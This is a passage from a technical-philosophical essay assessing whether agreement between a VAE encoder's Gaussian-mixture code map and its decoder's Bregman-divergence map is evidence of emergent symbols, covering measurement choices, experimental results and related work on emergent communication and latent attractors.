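In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a network's internal activity represents a property of its input: the activity must bear information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activity to misrepresent the property. Together, these require more than a statistical link. Harding wrote about language models but divides them into an upstream "encoder" and a downstream "decoder", so the criteria transfer easily to a VAE whose task is reconstruction.

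To test for information, a researcher trains a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts the property from the internal vector. If $S$ is the shape in the drawing, $z$ is the latent and $L$ is the probe's expected cross-entropy loss, then

$$I(S;z)\;\ge\;H(S)-L.$$

With three equally common shapes, $H(S)$ is 1.58 bits. If a probe has a loss of 0.3 bits, the latents therefore carry at least 1.28 bits about the shape.

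To test whether the decoder uses the shape information in a latent, the researcher edits the latent so that it reveals less about the shape but just as much about everything else, such as size and stroke thickness, and checks whether the reconstruction gets worse. If the edit also scrambled the stroke thickness, a worse reconstruction would not show that the decoder had been using the shape. The edit must also reduce what every plausible probe can recover about the shape, because nobody knows in advance how the decoder extracts it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that many probes can be equally accurate while relying on different directions in the latent space, so accuracy alone does not reveal which direction the model uses. Similarly, a code map is one way of dividing up the latents, and the decoder may not divide them the same way.

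Agreement does not distinguish correct representation from misrepresentation. Suppose the encoder puts a carelessly drawn circle among the triangles, and the decoder produces a triangle. Both maps give the latent the triangles' code, so the drawing counts towards agreement, but it is an error by Harding's criterion of misrepresentation. We can test for the error by moving the latent so that probes identify a circle, while leaving its other properties alone. The reconstruction should then improve.

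Philosophers care about error because of a puzzle that *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls Fodor's disjunction problem. Assigning a code to a carelessly drawn circle is a mistake if the code means "triangle", but not if it means "triangle or carelessly drawn circle". An operational codebook does not determine which meaning is correct, because a cell contains whatever falls inside it. Harding's criteria at least provide a standard for error, because the task is to reproduce the original drawing and a triangle is a poor reproduction of a circle.

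Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects the criterion of misrepresentation. Yetman instead requires that a state carry information the system can exploit, that exploiting this information enable robust behaviour, and that the state help cause that behaviour. Yetman argues that errors need not explain failure, because a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map of Toronto on which only the highways are right. That seems correct about failure, but it doesn't count against Harding's version of the criterion, which requires only that misrepresentation be possible. The map does misrepresent the side streets.

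A drawback of Harding's approach is that the researcher must name the property first. If a code tracks some mixture of slant and stroke thickness that has no name, someone must specify that mixture before applying the criteria. Some neuroscientists avoid this with a different definition. *Time Is of the Essence*, a paper on neural codes, counts a pattern of activity as a code if it causally drives the brain's computation. The rest of the nervous system does the "interpreting", so no person has to understand the result. This looks like a better model for defining "reading" operationally than a match between two labels, because it requires the system itself to respond to the code.

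### Where the meaning came from

Philosophers of symbol grounding also ask who supplied the meaning. In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi forbid supplying an artificial agent with meanings, a rule they call the zero semantical commitment condition. The agent may still compute, perceive and learn as much as it can.

They argue that even networks that learn without labels fail the condition, because the designers still build in biases and feature detectors, and an outsider still has to check whether the groups the network finds make sense. With a VAE, the outsider is the researcher who decodes the centre of cell 3, sees a circle and writes "circle" in the dictionary. The dictionary breaches the condition, while Hayashi's definition doesn't, but only because it includes no attempt at grounding.

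Müller (2015) argues in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* that nothing can meet the condition, not even Taddeo and Floridi's own later proposal, *A praxical solution of the symbol grounding problem* (2007), which builds meaning from agents' interactions with their environment. If Müller is right, VAEs are not unusual in failing the condition. It still matters whether a claimed meaning came from the network or from the person describing it.

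### Whether the vocabulary overclaims

There are good reasons to use operational language. Two laboratories with the same model, code maps and sampling method should get the same joint code table up to sampling error, but they might never agree on whether code 3 means "circle" or "round thing". The definition also allows for codes that match no human concept. A researcher who had to name every code before measuring anything would probably choose the nearest familiar word, and so attribute a human category to the model.

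The words still carry their ordinary associations. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) recounts Drew McDermott's 1976 complaint about giving parts of programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called "wishful mnemonics". *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) objects to "suggestive definitions", which bring in connotations that nobody has argued for, but grants that such language can be a fruitful source of inspiration when properly qualified. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) uses a harsher word, "glosslighting", for evoking a term's familiar meaning while keeping a narrow technical definition to retreat to.

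Hayashi qualifies "semantics" in the sentence that introduces it, which is about all one can ask of a definition. But Hayashi also hopes in the May paper that practitioners will avoid "over-interpreting latent usage as shared meaning", and offers agreement as the missing check, so a reader could easily conclude that agreement measures shared meaning. Liu's wording is more open to this kind of misreading. Liu disclaims any recovery of "true semantics", but the paper's title, which many more people will see than the disclaimer, includes "Emergent Discrete Symbols", and Liu calls the framework's quantiser a "Discrete Semantic Layer".

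Hayashi's "semantics" also differs from ordinary semantics, because renumbering the decoder's codes changes it even though the network and anything a code could plausibly be about stay the same. The word "reads" similarly departs from its ordinary meaning, because an ordinary decoder never takes a code as input.

Another objection is that the definition excludes too little. In the October paper, Hayashi takes the two code maps as given, and the general results hold for any fixed pair. So we could cut the sheet of paper into three vertical strips, each holding a third of the latents, and use the same strips as both maps. Agreement is then 100%, all three codes are in use, and the codes carry the maximum possible information about each other. The same would be true for an untrained network. If matching partitions were enough for symbols, any division of the latents into bins would produce symbols,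 as long as both maps used it. Yetman quotes a similar complaint from the philosopher William Ramsey, that a theory of representation becomes "utterly vacuous" once every causal step inside a network counts as a representation.

Hayashi can fairly reply that the definition is of a codebook, not a symbol, and that a match in the experiments is a real finding because the decoder's map depends on what the decoder actually produces. This answers the charge that Hayashi defines symbols too loosely, but it doesn't help show that a match is evidence of symbols.

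If a team finds 95% agreement with ten codes, a careful report would be, "On latents sampled from the aggregate posterior, the two maps described in our appendix gave the same code in 95% of cases, with all ten codes in use." It would be overreaching to write, "The network has invented ten symbols, and its encoder and decoder agree on what they mean." This implies that the network chose the number of codes, when the team did, and it treats matching labels as matching meanings. "The decoder reads 95% of the encoder's codes correctly" is harder to judge, because it is accurate under Hayashi's definitions, but readers who haven't seen them will probably take it to mean the same as the overreaching version.

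*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* recommends plainer substitutes when writing for outsiders, such as "parameter updates or inference-time adaptation" for "learning". Here "bin" could replace "symbol", and "the decoder's map assigns" could replace "the decoder reads". The careful sentence needs no changes, but the overreaching one becomes "the network has invented ten bins", which is plainly false if the team drew the bins.

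## Building the two partitions and measuring their agreement

Both code maps involve choices that can change the agreement figure a great deal, so the details of their construction matter.

### The encoder's map

The encoder's partition starts from a summary of where the encoded data lie, usually a Gaussian mixture, which approximates the distribution by K overlapping Gaussians. Each component $c$ has a centre $\mu_c$, a covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ that describes its width and orientation, and a weight $\pi_c$, which is the share of the data it accounts for. A standard algorithm adjusts these parameters until the mixture fits the data. With K = 3, if the drawings of circles, triangles and squares form three clusters in the latent space, each component should fit one cluster. The algorithm still returns three components if the latents form one smooth peak, and they divide the peak between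 them.

Each latent then goes to the component most likely to have produced it. In Hayashi's notation, the encoder code of $z$ is the $c$ with the smallest value of

$$\Phi_c(z)=\tfrac12 (z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c)+\tfrac12\log|\Sigma_c|-\log\pi_c .$$

The first term is half the squared distance from the centre, measured in units of the component's width. The second term penalises wide components, which spread their probability thinly, and the third favours components that hold a lot of data.

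*Clustering of Acoustic Environments with Variational Autoencoders for Hearing Devices* (2025) also assigns each item to its most probable mixture component, but there the mixture is the prior, so training itself encourages the latents to cluster. The clusters therefore result partly from the designer's choices, as they do with a VQ-VAE's codebook. Hayashi instead fits the mixture after training, to VAEs whose prior is a single Gaussian.

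The shape of the cells depends on the fitted widths and weights. Suppose the latent space is a line with two components, centred at 0 and 4. If both have width 1 and equal weight, the border lies halfway, at 2. In more dimensions, equal widths and weights give a Voronoi diagram, in which each latent goes to its nearest centre and all borders are flat. If the component at 0 instead holds 90% of the data, the border on the line moves to 2.55, so the rarer component's cell shrinks. When only the weights differ, borders are still flat but no longer lie halfway between the centres.

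Unequal widths can split a cell into separate pieces. If the weights are equal but the component at 4 has width 3, the cell of the component at 0 covers only −2.67 to 1.67, and the wide component's cell covers everything on both sides. A latent at −5 therefore receives the code of the component centred at 4, although it is closer to the centre at 0. In more dimensions, the borders are generally curved, and a cell can again be in several pieces. Latents far from the data tend to go to whichever component is widest in their direction, which matters when we label latents other than those used to fit the mixture.

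Fitting a mixture requires choosing the number of components, K. *Reward driven discovery of the optimal microstructure representations with invariant variational autoencoders* (2025) discusses two criteria for this choice. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) rewards a close fit and penalises complexity, and the integrated completed likelihood (ICL) also favours well-separated clusters. A single cluster in a VAE's latent space averages the encoder's distributions for many inputs and often isn't shaped like one Gaussian, so selecting K by BIC may give several components for a cluster that ICL would tend to cover with one. If the latents followed the standard Gaussian prior exactly, BIC would select a single component, whereas fixing K at ten in advance would still produce ten cells.

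The cells also don't have to correspond one to one with familiar categories. *Learning novel representations of variable sources from multi-modal Gaia data via autoencoders* (2025) fitted a mixture model to the 15-dimensional latent space of an autoencoder trained on stars whose brightness varies. Four of the resulting clusters consisted mainly of eclipsing binaries (pairs of stars that pass in front of each other), and two were pure clusters of RR Lyrae stars, a type of pulsating star. If each cluster were a code, eclipsing binaries would have four codes, though astronomers regard them as one class.

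### The decoder's map

The Gaia study also decoded the centres of clusters to see what a typical member looked like. Hayashi builds the decoder's map from the same kind of output. Let $d(z)$ be the decoder's output at the latent $z$. Decoding each centre gives K prototypes, $d_c=d(\mu_c)$. To label any other latent, we decode it and find the prototype that its output most resembles:

$$c_{\text{dec}}(z)=\arg\min_c D_F\big(d(z)\,\|\,d_c\big).$$

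The shared centres give the two maps the same numbering and a head start towards agreement.

To say which prototype an image most resembles, we need a measure of difference between images. The measure $D_F$ is a Bregman divergence. Nielsen, Boissonnat and Nock (2007), in *Bregman Voronoi Diagrams*, define this family of measures from a strictly convex function $F$:

$$D_F(p\,\|\,q)=F(p)-F(q)-\langle\nabla F(q),\,p-q\rangle .$$

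When $p$ and $q$ are single numbers, the divergence is the height of the graph of $F$ at $p$ above its tangent line at $q$. It is never negative, because a convex curve never lies below its tangents, and it is zero only when $p$ equals $q$.

If $F(x)=x^2$, the formula becomes $p^2-q^2-2q(p-q)$, which is $(p-q)^2$. So squared error is a Bregman divergence. For an image, we add up the squared errors of the pixels.

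For black-and-white drawings, the decoder gives each pixel a probability of being black, so a better choice is $F(x)=x\log x+(1-x)\log(1-x)$. This gives the Bernoulli case:

$$D_F(p\,\|\,q)=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins.

The two measures can give different nearest prototypes. Suppose an image has one pixel, and the decoder gives it a 0.20 probability of being black. Prototype A has a probability of 0.02 and prototype B has 0.45. The squared errors are 0.032 for A and 0.063 for B, so A is nearer. The Bernoulli divergences are 0.298 for A and 0.138 for B, so B is nearer. A's divergence is larger because the Bernoulli divergence heavily penalises a prototype whose probability of black is close to zero when the decoder's is 0.20.

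For the decoder's map, Hayashi prefers to compare images by Bernoulli divergence when the decoder is Bernoulli, because that divergence matches the reconstruction loss used in training, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the latent. Hayashi treats it as a surrogate when pixels are grey, since the Bernoulli formula is a proper likelihood only when each pixel is black or white. For Gaussian decoders, such as those Hayashi trained on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), squared error matches the loss.

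The order of the two arguments also matters. The divergence of 0.20 from 0.02 is 0.298, while the reverse is 0.153. Nielsen and colleagues therefore distinguish two types of diagram. Hayashi uses the type in which the prototype comes second. Borders in this type are flat because $F(p)$ is the same for every prototype and cancels when we compare two of them, leaving an expression linear in $p$. Putting the prototype first generally gives curved borders.

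These flat borders are in the space of images, which for MNIST has 784 dimensions, one per pixel. The corresponding border in the latent space consists of all latents whose decoded images fall on the flat border, and the decoder determines how it bends.

The two maps can disagree because the encoder's map compares positions in latent space, while the decoder's map compares images. Suppose latents are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and the encoder's map has two equally wide and equally weighted components centred at 0.25 and 0.75, so its border is at 0.5. Suppose also that the decoder draws shapes whose corners have a sharpness equal to the square of the latent's position. The prototypes then have sharpness 0.0625 and 0.5625. By squared error, the border between them is at a sharpness of 0.3125, which corresponds to a latent at 0.56. The maps disagree about every latent between 0.5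 and 0.56, so agreement is 94%. The encoder and decoder may still work together well in such a model, since the maps disagree only because equal steps in latent space do not produce equal changes in the drawing.

A full Gaussian mixture may be hard to fit reliably in high-dimensional latent spaces. Hayashi suggests alternatives such as k-means clustering, which assigns each latent to the nearest of K cluster centres, or projecting the latents into fewer dimensions before fitting the mixture. Each gives a legitimate code map, but the choice of method may change the map's borders and therefore its agreement with the decoder's map.

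### Filling in the table

With both maps fixed, the measurement itself is simple. We pick a drawing at random, draw a latent from its blot, look up the latent's code on each map, and add one to the matching cell of the joint code table. After 1,000 draws, the table might look like this:

| | Decoder code 1 | Decoder code 2 | Decoder code 3 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Encoder code 1 | 380 | 15 | 5 | 400 |
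| Encoder code 2 | 20 | 270 | 10 | 300 |
| Encoder code 3 | 10 | 10 | 280 | 300 |
| Total | 410 | 295 | 295 | 1,000 |

Agreement is the share of draws on the diagonal:

$$A=\frac{380+270+280}{1000}=0.93.$$

If the two codes were independent but kept the same frequencies, they would still match on about 34% of draws.

The effective code rate measures how much one code tells us about the other. If $P(i)$ and $P(j)$ are the shares of draws in row $i$ and column $j$, and $P(i,j)$ is again the share in the cell where they meet, then

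$$R_{\text{eff}}=\sum_{i,j}P(i,j)\log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)} .$$

If the codes were independent, the top left cell would hold 0.40 × 0.41, or 16.4%, of the draws. It holds 38%, so it contributes 0.38 × log(0.38/0.164), or 0.319 nats. The three diagonal cells together contribute 0.943 nats. The other six cells hold fewer draws than they would by chance, so they subtract 0.152 nats. The code rate is therefore about 0.79 nats. The maximum for three codes is log 3, or 1.10 nats, which occurs when the codes are equally common and always match.

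So 7% disagreement puts the code rate more than a quarter below its maximum. The code rate can also be used to detect collapse, because it would fall to zero if all 1,000 draws landed in the top left cell.

Sampling error is easy to control. Hayashi bounds it with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of an average of independent results. With 1,000 independent draws, the true agreement is within 0.043 of the estimate with at least 95% confidence. With 20,000 draws, the margin falls below 0.01. These margins cover only sampling error for one trained model with fixed maps, and other sources of variation can be far larger.

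### Four small datasets

In the main audit, Hayashi applied this procedure to four small datasets. The digits dataset contains small images of handwritten digits, and the wine dataset contains chemical measurements of wines from three grape varieties. The breast cancer dataset contains measurements of cells from benign and malignant tumours, and two moons is an artificial set of points forming two interlocking crescents. For each dataset, Hayashi trained five VAEs from different random starts (seeds) for 800 passes through the data, and set K to the known number of classes.

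Because the latent spaces had only two dimensions, Hayashi could lay a 41-by-41 grid over them and replace difficult integrals with sums over the grid points. Hayashi measured agreement in two ways. One labels only the encoder's mean for each input, which is the centre of its blot. The other weights the grid points by the encoder's distributions, which approximates the agreement we would get by sampling from them. The table gives averages over the five seeds, with the code rate measured at the means.

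| Dataset | K | Agreement at encoder means | Agreement over encoder distributions | Code rate as share of maximum | Rate of the VAE (nats) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Digits | 10 | 0.746 | 0.700 | 0.709 | 3.43 |
| Wine | 3 | 0.942 | 0.865 | 0.813 | 1.79 |
| Breast cancer | 2 | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.600 | 2.60 |
| Two moons | 2 | 0.994 | 0.522 | 0.960 | 0.23 |

On digits, both maps used all ten codes, so a histogram of code use would not have shown that they disagreed about roughly 30% of the encoder's probability. On breast cancer, agreement at the means was 92%, but the code rate was only 60% of its maximum, because with two codes even a modest number of mismatches removes much of the information that one code gives about the other.

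Agreement also varied with the random seed. Over the encoder's distributions, it ranged from 0.628 to 0.858 across the five seeds on digits, and from 0.731 to 0.940 on wine. Two teams using the same data and method could therefore report 73% and 94% agreement on wine if each trained only one model.

The audit is good evidence that researchers can calculate these quantities and that the results vary, but weak evidence about the VAEs people use in practice, which usually have many more latent dimensions. Hayashi presents it as a check on the method, not as a benchmark.

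### Means and draws

On two moons, the same five models had an agreement of 0.994 at the means but only 0.522 over the encoder's distributions. The second figure is close to chance, since with two codes, labels chosen uniformly at random would match half the time.

Hayashi attributes the drop in agreement to posterior mass crossing code boundaries, since the posteriors are wide enough for many draws to land in another cell. This is true but incomplete. Agreement compares two labels of the same latent, so crossing a boundary makes no difference if both partitions have that boundary in the same place. For agreement to fall this far, draws must land away from the means, in regions where the two partitions differ.

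Results from October suggest that the gap in agreement between means and draws comes from applying a map to latents unlike those used to fit it. Hayashi trained six VAEs on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, and fitted the encoder's mixture to the means. Agreement was 0.37 to 0.52 higher at the means than on draws. Hayashi then refitted the mixture to one draw per training image, without retraining the networks. The gap shrank to between 0.002 and 0.012, so the mismatch in latents accounted for nearly all of it on these models.

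The same thing may have happened on two moons. Only one of the two latent dimensions was active, meaning that the encoder's means varied appreciably in only one direction. In the other direction, the draws would still spread roughly as widely as the prior. If the mixture was fitted to the means, it would be very thin in that direction, and most draws would lie far outside it, where slight differences in width determine the code. This is a guess, because Hayashi did not report a refit on two moons.

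For a VAE, measuring agreement at draws is a better default than measuring it at the means, because the decoder receives draws during training. On two moons, the codes at the means divided the inputs almost evenly in two, so they carried about 0.69 nats of information about the input. The information that a draw carries about its input cannot exceed the rate on average, and the rate was only 0.23 nats. The code at the means therefore carried much more information about the input than the decoder could have obtained from the draws.

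Agreement at the means is still useful for a system that stores and decodes only means, as many retrieval systems do. The two figures can also be nearly equal. In the five MNIST models from October, agreement was 0.771 at the means and 0.770 on draws.

### Encoded data and the prior

The drop from 0.770 on encoded data to 0.525 under the prior was measured on those MNIST models, which had ten latent dimensions. Hayashi took 16 draws for each of 10,000 test images and 20,000 draws from the prior. The standard errors across the five seeds were below 0.01.

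Latents drawn from the prior can fall where the encoder rarely places any. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) notes that trained VAEs usually have regions that are likely under the prior but very unlikely under the aggregate posterior, so training almost never visits them. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) calls this the hole problem and points out that it can spoil generated samples. In a hole, the encoder's map extrapolates from data that lie elsewhere, and the decoder produces images that training has barely corrected, so there is little reason to expect their labels to match.

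The generated images also became less faithful to their codes. Hayashi had a separate classifier judge whether each decoded image showed the digit most often associated with its encoder code. The classifier found a match for 70% of draws from encoded data and 39% of draws from the prior. We could not safely fix the mismatch by re-encoding the generated images, because a VAE does not necessarily encode typical samples from its own decoder consistently (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020, *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*).

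Many researchers multiply the divergence term of the VAE objective by a weight, and raising this weight can narrow the difference between the two agreement figures. *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (2025) explains that the weight largely controls how severe the holes are. At a very high weight, the aggregate posterior approximately matches the prior and the holes become negligible, but the model reconstructs its inputs less accurately. A small difference can therefore come from a model that has learned very little about its inputs.

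The drop on MNIST did not generalize. Hayashi specified a replication in advance, using FashionMNIST and SVHN, latent spaces of 16 and 32 dimensions, and three seeds for each of the four combinations. A combination counted as a replication only if agreement dropped by more than 0.05 in all three seeds and the classifier's score also fell. None of the four combinations met both conditions. For FashionMNIST with 32 dimensions, agreement was higher under the prior in every seed.

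This null result is hard to interpret. In 11 of the 12 models, nearly all draws fell into five or fewer of the ten codes, so there was often no working code whose agreement could drop. When Hayashi fitted the encoder's map to draws instead of means, all 12 models used all ten codes again.

A larger experiment, with 80 combinations of dataset and settings and three seeds each, confirmed that the choice of latents used to fit the map matters. The agreement drop appeared in 2 combinations when the map was fitted to encoder means, in 28 when it was fitted to encoder draws, and in none when it was fitted to draws from the prior. So the drop on MNIST is solid evidence about those five models and that way of fitting the map, but not about how much agreement another VAE would lose.

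### Changing the map on one model

In that larger experiment, Hayashi trained 240 VAEs on MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The gap between a model's highest and lowest agreement across four code maps had a median of 0.565 and a maximum of 0.921, and it exceeded 0.1 in all but one model.

The map would probably matter less in a healthy VAE than it does in these models. Hayashi trained many of them with large weights on the divergence term, and their draws often used only a few codes. When most draws fall far from the latents used for fitting, a small change to the map can relabel nearly all of them.

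The effect also appears, though it is smaller, in probabilistic principal component analysis, a simple linear relative of the VAE whose probabilities can be calculated exactly. Hayashi tested three maps on this model. One assigned latents to the nearest class average, another measured the distance relative to how widely the latents spread in each direction, and the third used k-means without class labels. Agreement was 0.90, 0.79 and 0.91 respectively on encoded data, and 0.77, 0.45 and 0.75 on latents drawn from the prior. The choice of map therefore changed agreement by up to 0.12 on encoded data and by more than 0.3 on latents drawn from the prior.

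Different maps suit different questions, so no single map is the correct one. Hayashi considers the freedom to choose an advantage because researchers can match the map to the task. For a retrieval system that uses k-means, for example, they should test the k-means cells. But they can't choose the map after seeing which one gives the highest agreement and then present the result as a property of the network. They have the same freedom in choosing the number of codes, K, because refitting with a different K changes the cells and can change the agreement.

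Hayashi's results show that an agreement percentage means little by itself. In May, one VAE trained on FashionMNIST had an agreement of 72.8%. In October, the six FashionMNIST models in the replication had agreements between 9.8% and 25.1% on draws, and between 46.7% and 68.0% at the means. The October models had more latent dimensions and the measurement had also changed, so we can't tell from the percentages alone how much each change affected the agreement.

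A usable report therefore states how the encoder's map was fitted and to which latents, where the decoder's prototypes came from, and which divergence was used to compare the two partitions. It also states K, how the researcher chose it, and whether the tested latents were means, draws from encoded data, or draws from the prior.

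## The case for reading high agreement as emergent symbols

A careful defender of the symbolic reading would offer more evidence than the agreement percentage. They would pick a VAE that uses all its codes, fix both maps before measuring anything, and then argue as follows.

1. Neither the training objective nor the architecture of an ordinary VAE asks for codes, let alone for two sets of codes that match.
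2. The decoder's map depends on what the decoder produces. If it matches the encoder's map while many codes are in use, the decoder responds to the distinctions that the encoder draws.
3. Those distinctions divide the latent space into discrete units, and the division belongs to the model rather than to the researcher.
4. If two parties treat the same discrete units alike, and a different arrangement would have served them equally well, they have a convention.

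High agreement combined with high code use would then reveal a discrete convention that nobody imposed, which is close to what most people mean by emergent symbols.

High agreement is some evidence of emergent symbols because the procedure doesn't guarantee it. The shared centres favour agreement, but they determine the decoder map's label only at the centre of each cell. In Hayashi's long training run, agreement was below 0.2 at one stage and above 0.97 at the end, with ten codes throughout. Ten equally common codes would match 10% of the time by chance, so something about the trained network has to explain the difference.

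### The encoder as sender, the decoder as receiver

The idea of a convention comes from Lewis's signalling game, and Hayashi shows how to describe a VAE as one. The state of the world is one of K kinds of input, the signal is the latent, and the receiver's action is the decoded drawing. Both players receive the same payoff, the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original drawing, minus the divergence of the encoder's distribution over latents from the prior. This difference is the VAE's training objective, so training a VAE amounts to teaching two players to do well at this game.

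The rate penalty favours leaving out details that do little to improve the reconstruction. With three equally common shapes, a latent that always identifies the shape requires an average rate of at least 1.10 nats, because the rate can't be lower than the information that latents carry about the drawings. If knowing the shape improves the reconstruction by 20 nats, it is worth encoding. If encoding a slight wobble in the line adds 2 nats to the rate and improves the reconstruction by only 0.5, it is better to leave the wobble out. A defender can say that training therefore favours a small set of distinctions that improve the reconstruction by more than they add to the rate, much as a language has words for some differences and not for others.

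However, the description assumes that the world comes in K kinds. A real encoder receives whole drawings, with no indication that they come in kinds. In the series that changes evenly from a circle to a square, a slightly wrong latent produces slightly wrong corners, so the players can do well without any borders. The penalty may lead them to transmit sharpness less precisely, but what they transmit can still vary continuously. Hayashi calls the game an idealisation, and treats agreement as a measure of how compatible the two maps are rather than as a full account of the game's equilibria.

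### A late rise in agreement

The most striking evidence for the symbolic reading comes from the long run, where agreement rose from 0.245 to 0.980. To generate the data, Hayashi sampled points from ten Gaussian clusters arranged on a grid and converted each point into a string of eight tokens, each with 16 possible values. The VAE had to reproduce the string from a two-dimensional latent. Collapse cannot explain the high agreement, because the effective code rate ended at 96% of its maximum.

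The timing is what makes the run interesting. On all three random seeds, the reconstruction loss levelled off long before agreement took off.

| Seed | Loss levels off (passes) | Agreement at that point | Agreement takes off (passes) | Final agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 18,351 | 0.160 | 45,300 | 0.982 |
| 1 | 16,002 | 0.194 | 43,500 | 0.972 |
| 2 | 19,808 | 0.149 | 43,600 | 0.984 |

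The networks seem to have learned the task first and settled on matching partitions some 24,000 to 27,000 passes later. If agreement were simply a by-product of good reconstruction, we might expect the two to improve together. A defender would say that the networks look like two players who already communicate well enough and then gradually standardise their code.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the loss had not fully levelled off. At that point it had completed about 70% of its eventual fall, while agreement had completed between 3% and 9% of its eventual rise. The remaining 30% of the improvement came later, and it may be the part of the task that brings the two partitions together. There were also only three seeds, and if either order were equally likely, all three would show this order an eighth of the time.

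The pattern did not appear in Hayashi's shorter experiments either. Across 20 runs on the four small datasets, with 800 passes each, the loss levelled off in 19 runs and agreement took off in one, but the take-off did not follow the plateau in any run. This is weak evidence against the pattern, because 800 passes is less than a fiftieth of the time agreement typically needed to take off in the long training run. The shorter runs do show that high agreement can arise without this sequence. None of the five wine runs had a take-off, yet their agreement at the encoder means averaged 0.942. Hayashi does not claim a general law of training and describes the pattern as dependent on the setting.

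The bigger difficulty is that the ten clusters were in the data before training began, and Hayashi then set K to ten. A defender can reply that human words also follow divisions already in the world, and that recovering ten kinds without labels is an achievement. I think that reply is right, but it changes the claim.

 The network would then have preserved a discreteness that it found in its inputs, rather than creating one.

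Varying the number of codes, K, provides a further test, because agreement should not favour any particular K if the borders are arbitrary. In a shorter run on the same kind of data, Hayashi refitted the maps without class labels. Agreement was about 0.88 with eight or ten codes and fell towards chance as K rose to 20, which suggests that ten is close to the model's own number of codes. But agreement did not single out a K on the small datasets. On two moons, which has two classes, agreement at the encoder means was at least 0.97 for every K from two to six.

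### Whether a continuous channel becomes discrete

Researchers on emergent communication had already asked whether discrete signals can form in a continuous channel. In *On the Spontaneous Emergence of Discrete and Compositional Signals*, Lan, Chemla and Steinert-Threlkeld (2020) trained a sender to communicate with a receiver through points in a two-dimensional space, with no codebook. The sender's input was a set of objects, each with five properties such as size and darkness, and an instruction such as "the largest" or "the darkest". There were ten instructions, one for each end of each property. The receiver's input was the message and a set of objects, and it had to produce the object that the instruction picked out.

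Lan and colleagues ran 20 random seeds in each of eight settings. The receiver saw the sender's objects in a different order in half of the settings and entirely new objects in the other half. In "strict" settings, each of the ten instructions picked out a different object.

After training, they grouped the messages with a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. They labelled each cluster with the instruction that most often produced it, and scored the result with F1, a measure of classification accuracy that is 1 when every message is in the right cluster. They also gave the receiver artificial messages, each the average of ten real messages from one cluster.

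| Setting | Receiver's objects | Cluster F1 | Accuracy with real messages | Accuracy with averaged messages |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict, 10 objects | same | 1.00 | 63.8% | 63.4% |
| Strict, 10 objects | new | 0.90 | 60.2% | 55.4% |
| Non-strict, 5 objects | same | 0.99 | 49.4% | 46.9% |
| Non-strict, 5 objects | new | 0.54 | 43.6% | 29.4% |
| Non-strict, 10 objects | same | 1.00 | 33.1% | 32.6% |
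| Non-strict, 10 objects | new | 0.99 | 31.9% | 31.5% |
| Non-strict, 15 objects | same | 1.00 | 27.6% | 28.2% |
| Non-strict, 15 objects | new | 1.00 | 28.0% | 27.9% |

The clusters were nearly perfect in seven of the eight settings. In most settings the receiver also did about as well with averaged messages as with real ones, so it did not depend on a message's exact position. When Lan and colleagues moved a message gradually from one cluster to another, the receiver's responses changed fairly abruptly. This is better evidence of discrete units than agreement between two partitions, because it tests whether the receiver treats different points in a cluster alike.

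The messages did not combine like words, though. If they did, the message for "darkest", minus the one for "lightest", plus the one for "smallest", should work as "largest". Messages built this way reduced accuracy by at least about 24 percentage points, to around chance.

The experiment shows that a continuous channel can become discrete without a codebook, but its designers supplied ten separate instructions. When the receiver has new objects, the instruction is the only useful thing to send, and ten tight clusters are a natural way to send one of ten things. A VAE trained on handwriting also has to convey slant and thickness, which vary continuously, so we can't assume its latents will cluster in the same way.

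Video is a harder case because nobody gives the encoder a list of things to encode. In Liu's study of V-JEPA 2, the mix of codes differed between categories of action, but code 5 was the most common in every category. Nearly all of the archery videos received code 5, as did about 90% of the bowling videos, and the other 10% of the bowling videos received code 4. Archery differed most from marching, where about 70% of the videos received code 5, 20% code 4 and 10% code 3.

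These percentages imply that the codes carry roughly 0.05 and 0.17 bits of information about the category, so the published figures of 0.036 and 0.117, labelled as bits, are probably in nats. Both values are small in either unit. Liu takes the shared dominant code as a sign that the encoder represents all the actions in one region, with graded differences inside it.

Even the graded differences are uncertain. Liu acknowledges that the tests treated patches of the same video as independent observations, although each category had only nine or ten videos, so a single video makes up about 10% of a category. If each video counted once, a difference as large as the one between archery and marching would arise by chance about one time in five. Liu also did not shuffle the category labels to see how often such differences would arise by chance.

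Fitting the quantiser gave little sign of natural groups. Of the three settings Liu tried, two collapsed, and the third used five of its eight codes. Liu suggests looking for clusters directly in the continuous latents. The study therefore gives some reason to think that codes can track content, but its evidence on discrete units is, if anything, against the symbolic reading.

### Borders that come from the network

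A defender of this reading needs borders that exist before anyone fits a code map. One way to look for them is to decode a latent, encode the result, and repeat. Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, found that this process often leads latents to a limited set of resting points. They call a resting point an attractor if nearby latents move towards it. Its basin is the set of all starting points that lead to it.

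Suppose the latent space is a line, and one round of decoding and encoding moves a latent from $z$ to $\tanh(2z)$. With repeated rounds, a latent that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85, and settles near 0.96. One that starts at −0.1 settles near −0.96. The two starting points are close together but lie in different basins, with the border at zero. The network determines that border and the number of basins, without a researcher choosing K.

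Attractors form where a round of decoding and encoding brings neighbouring latents closer together. In the example, the slope of the function is 0.17 at the attractors, so small differences shrink to about a sixth of their size each round. At zero the slope is 2, so differences double. Fumero and colleagues give several reasons why trained autoencoders tend to shrink differences near their data:

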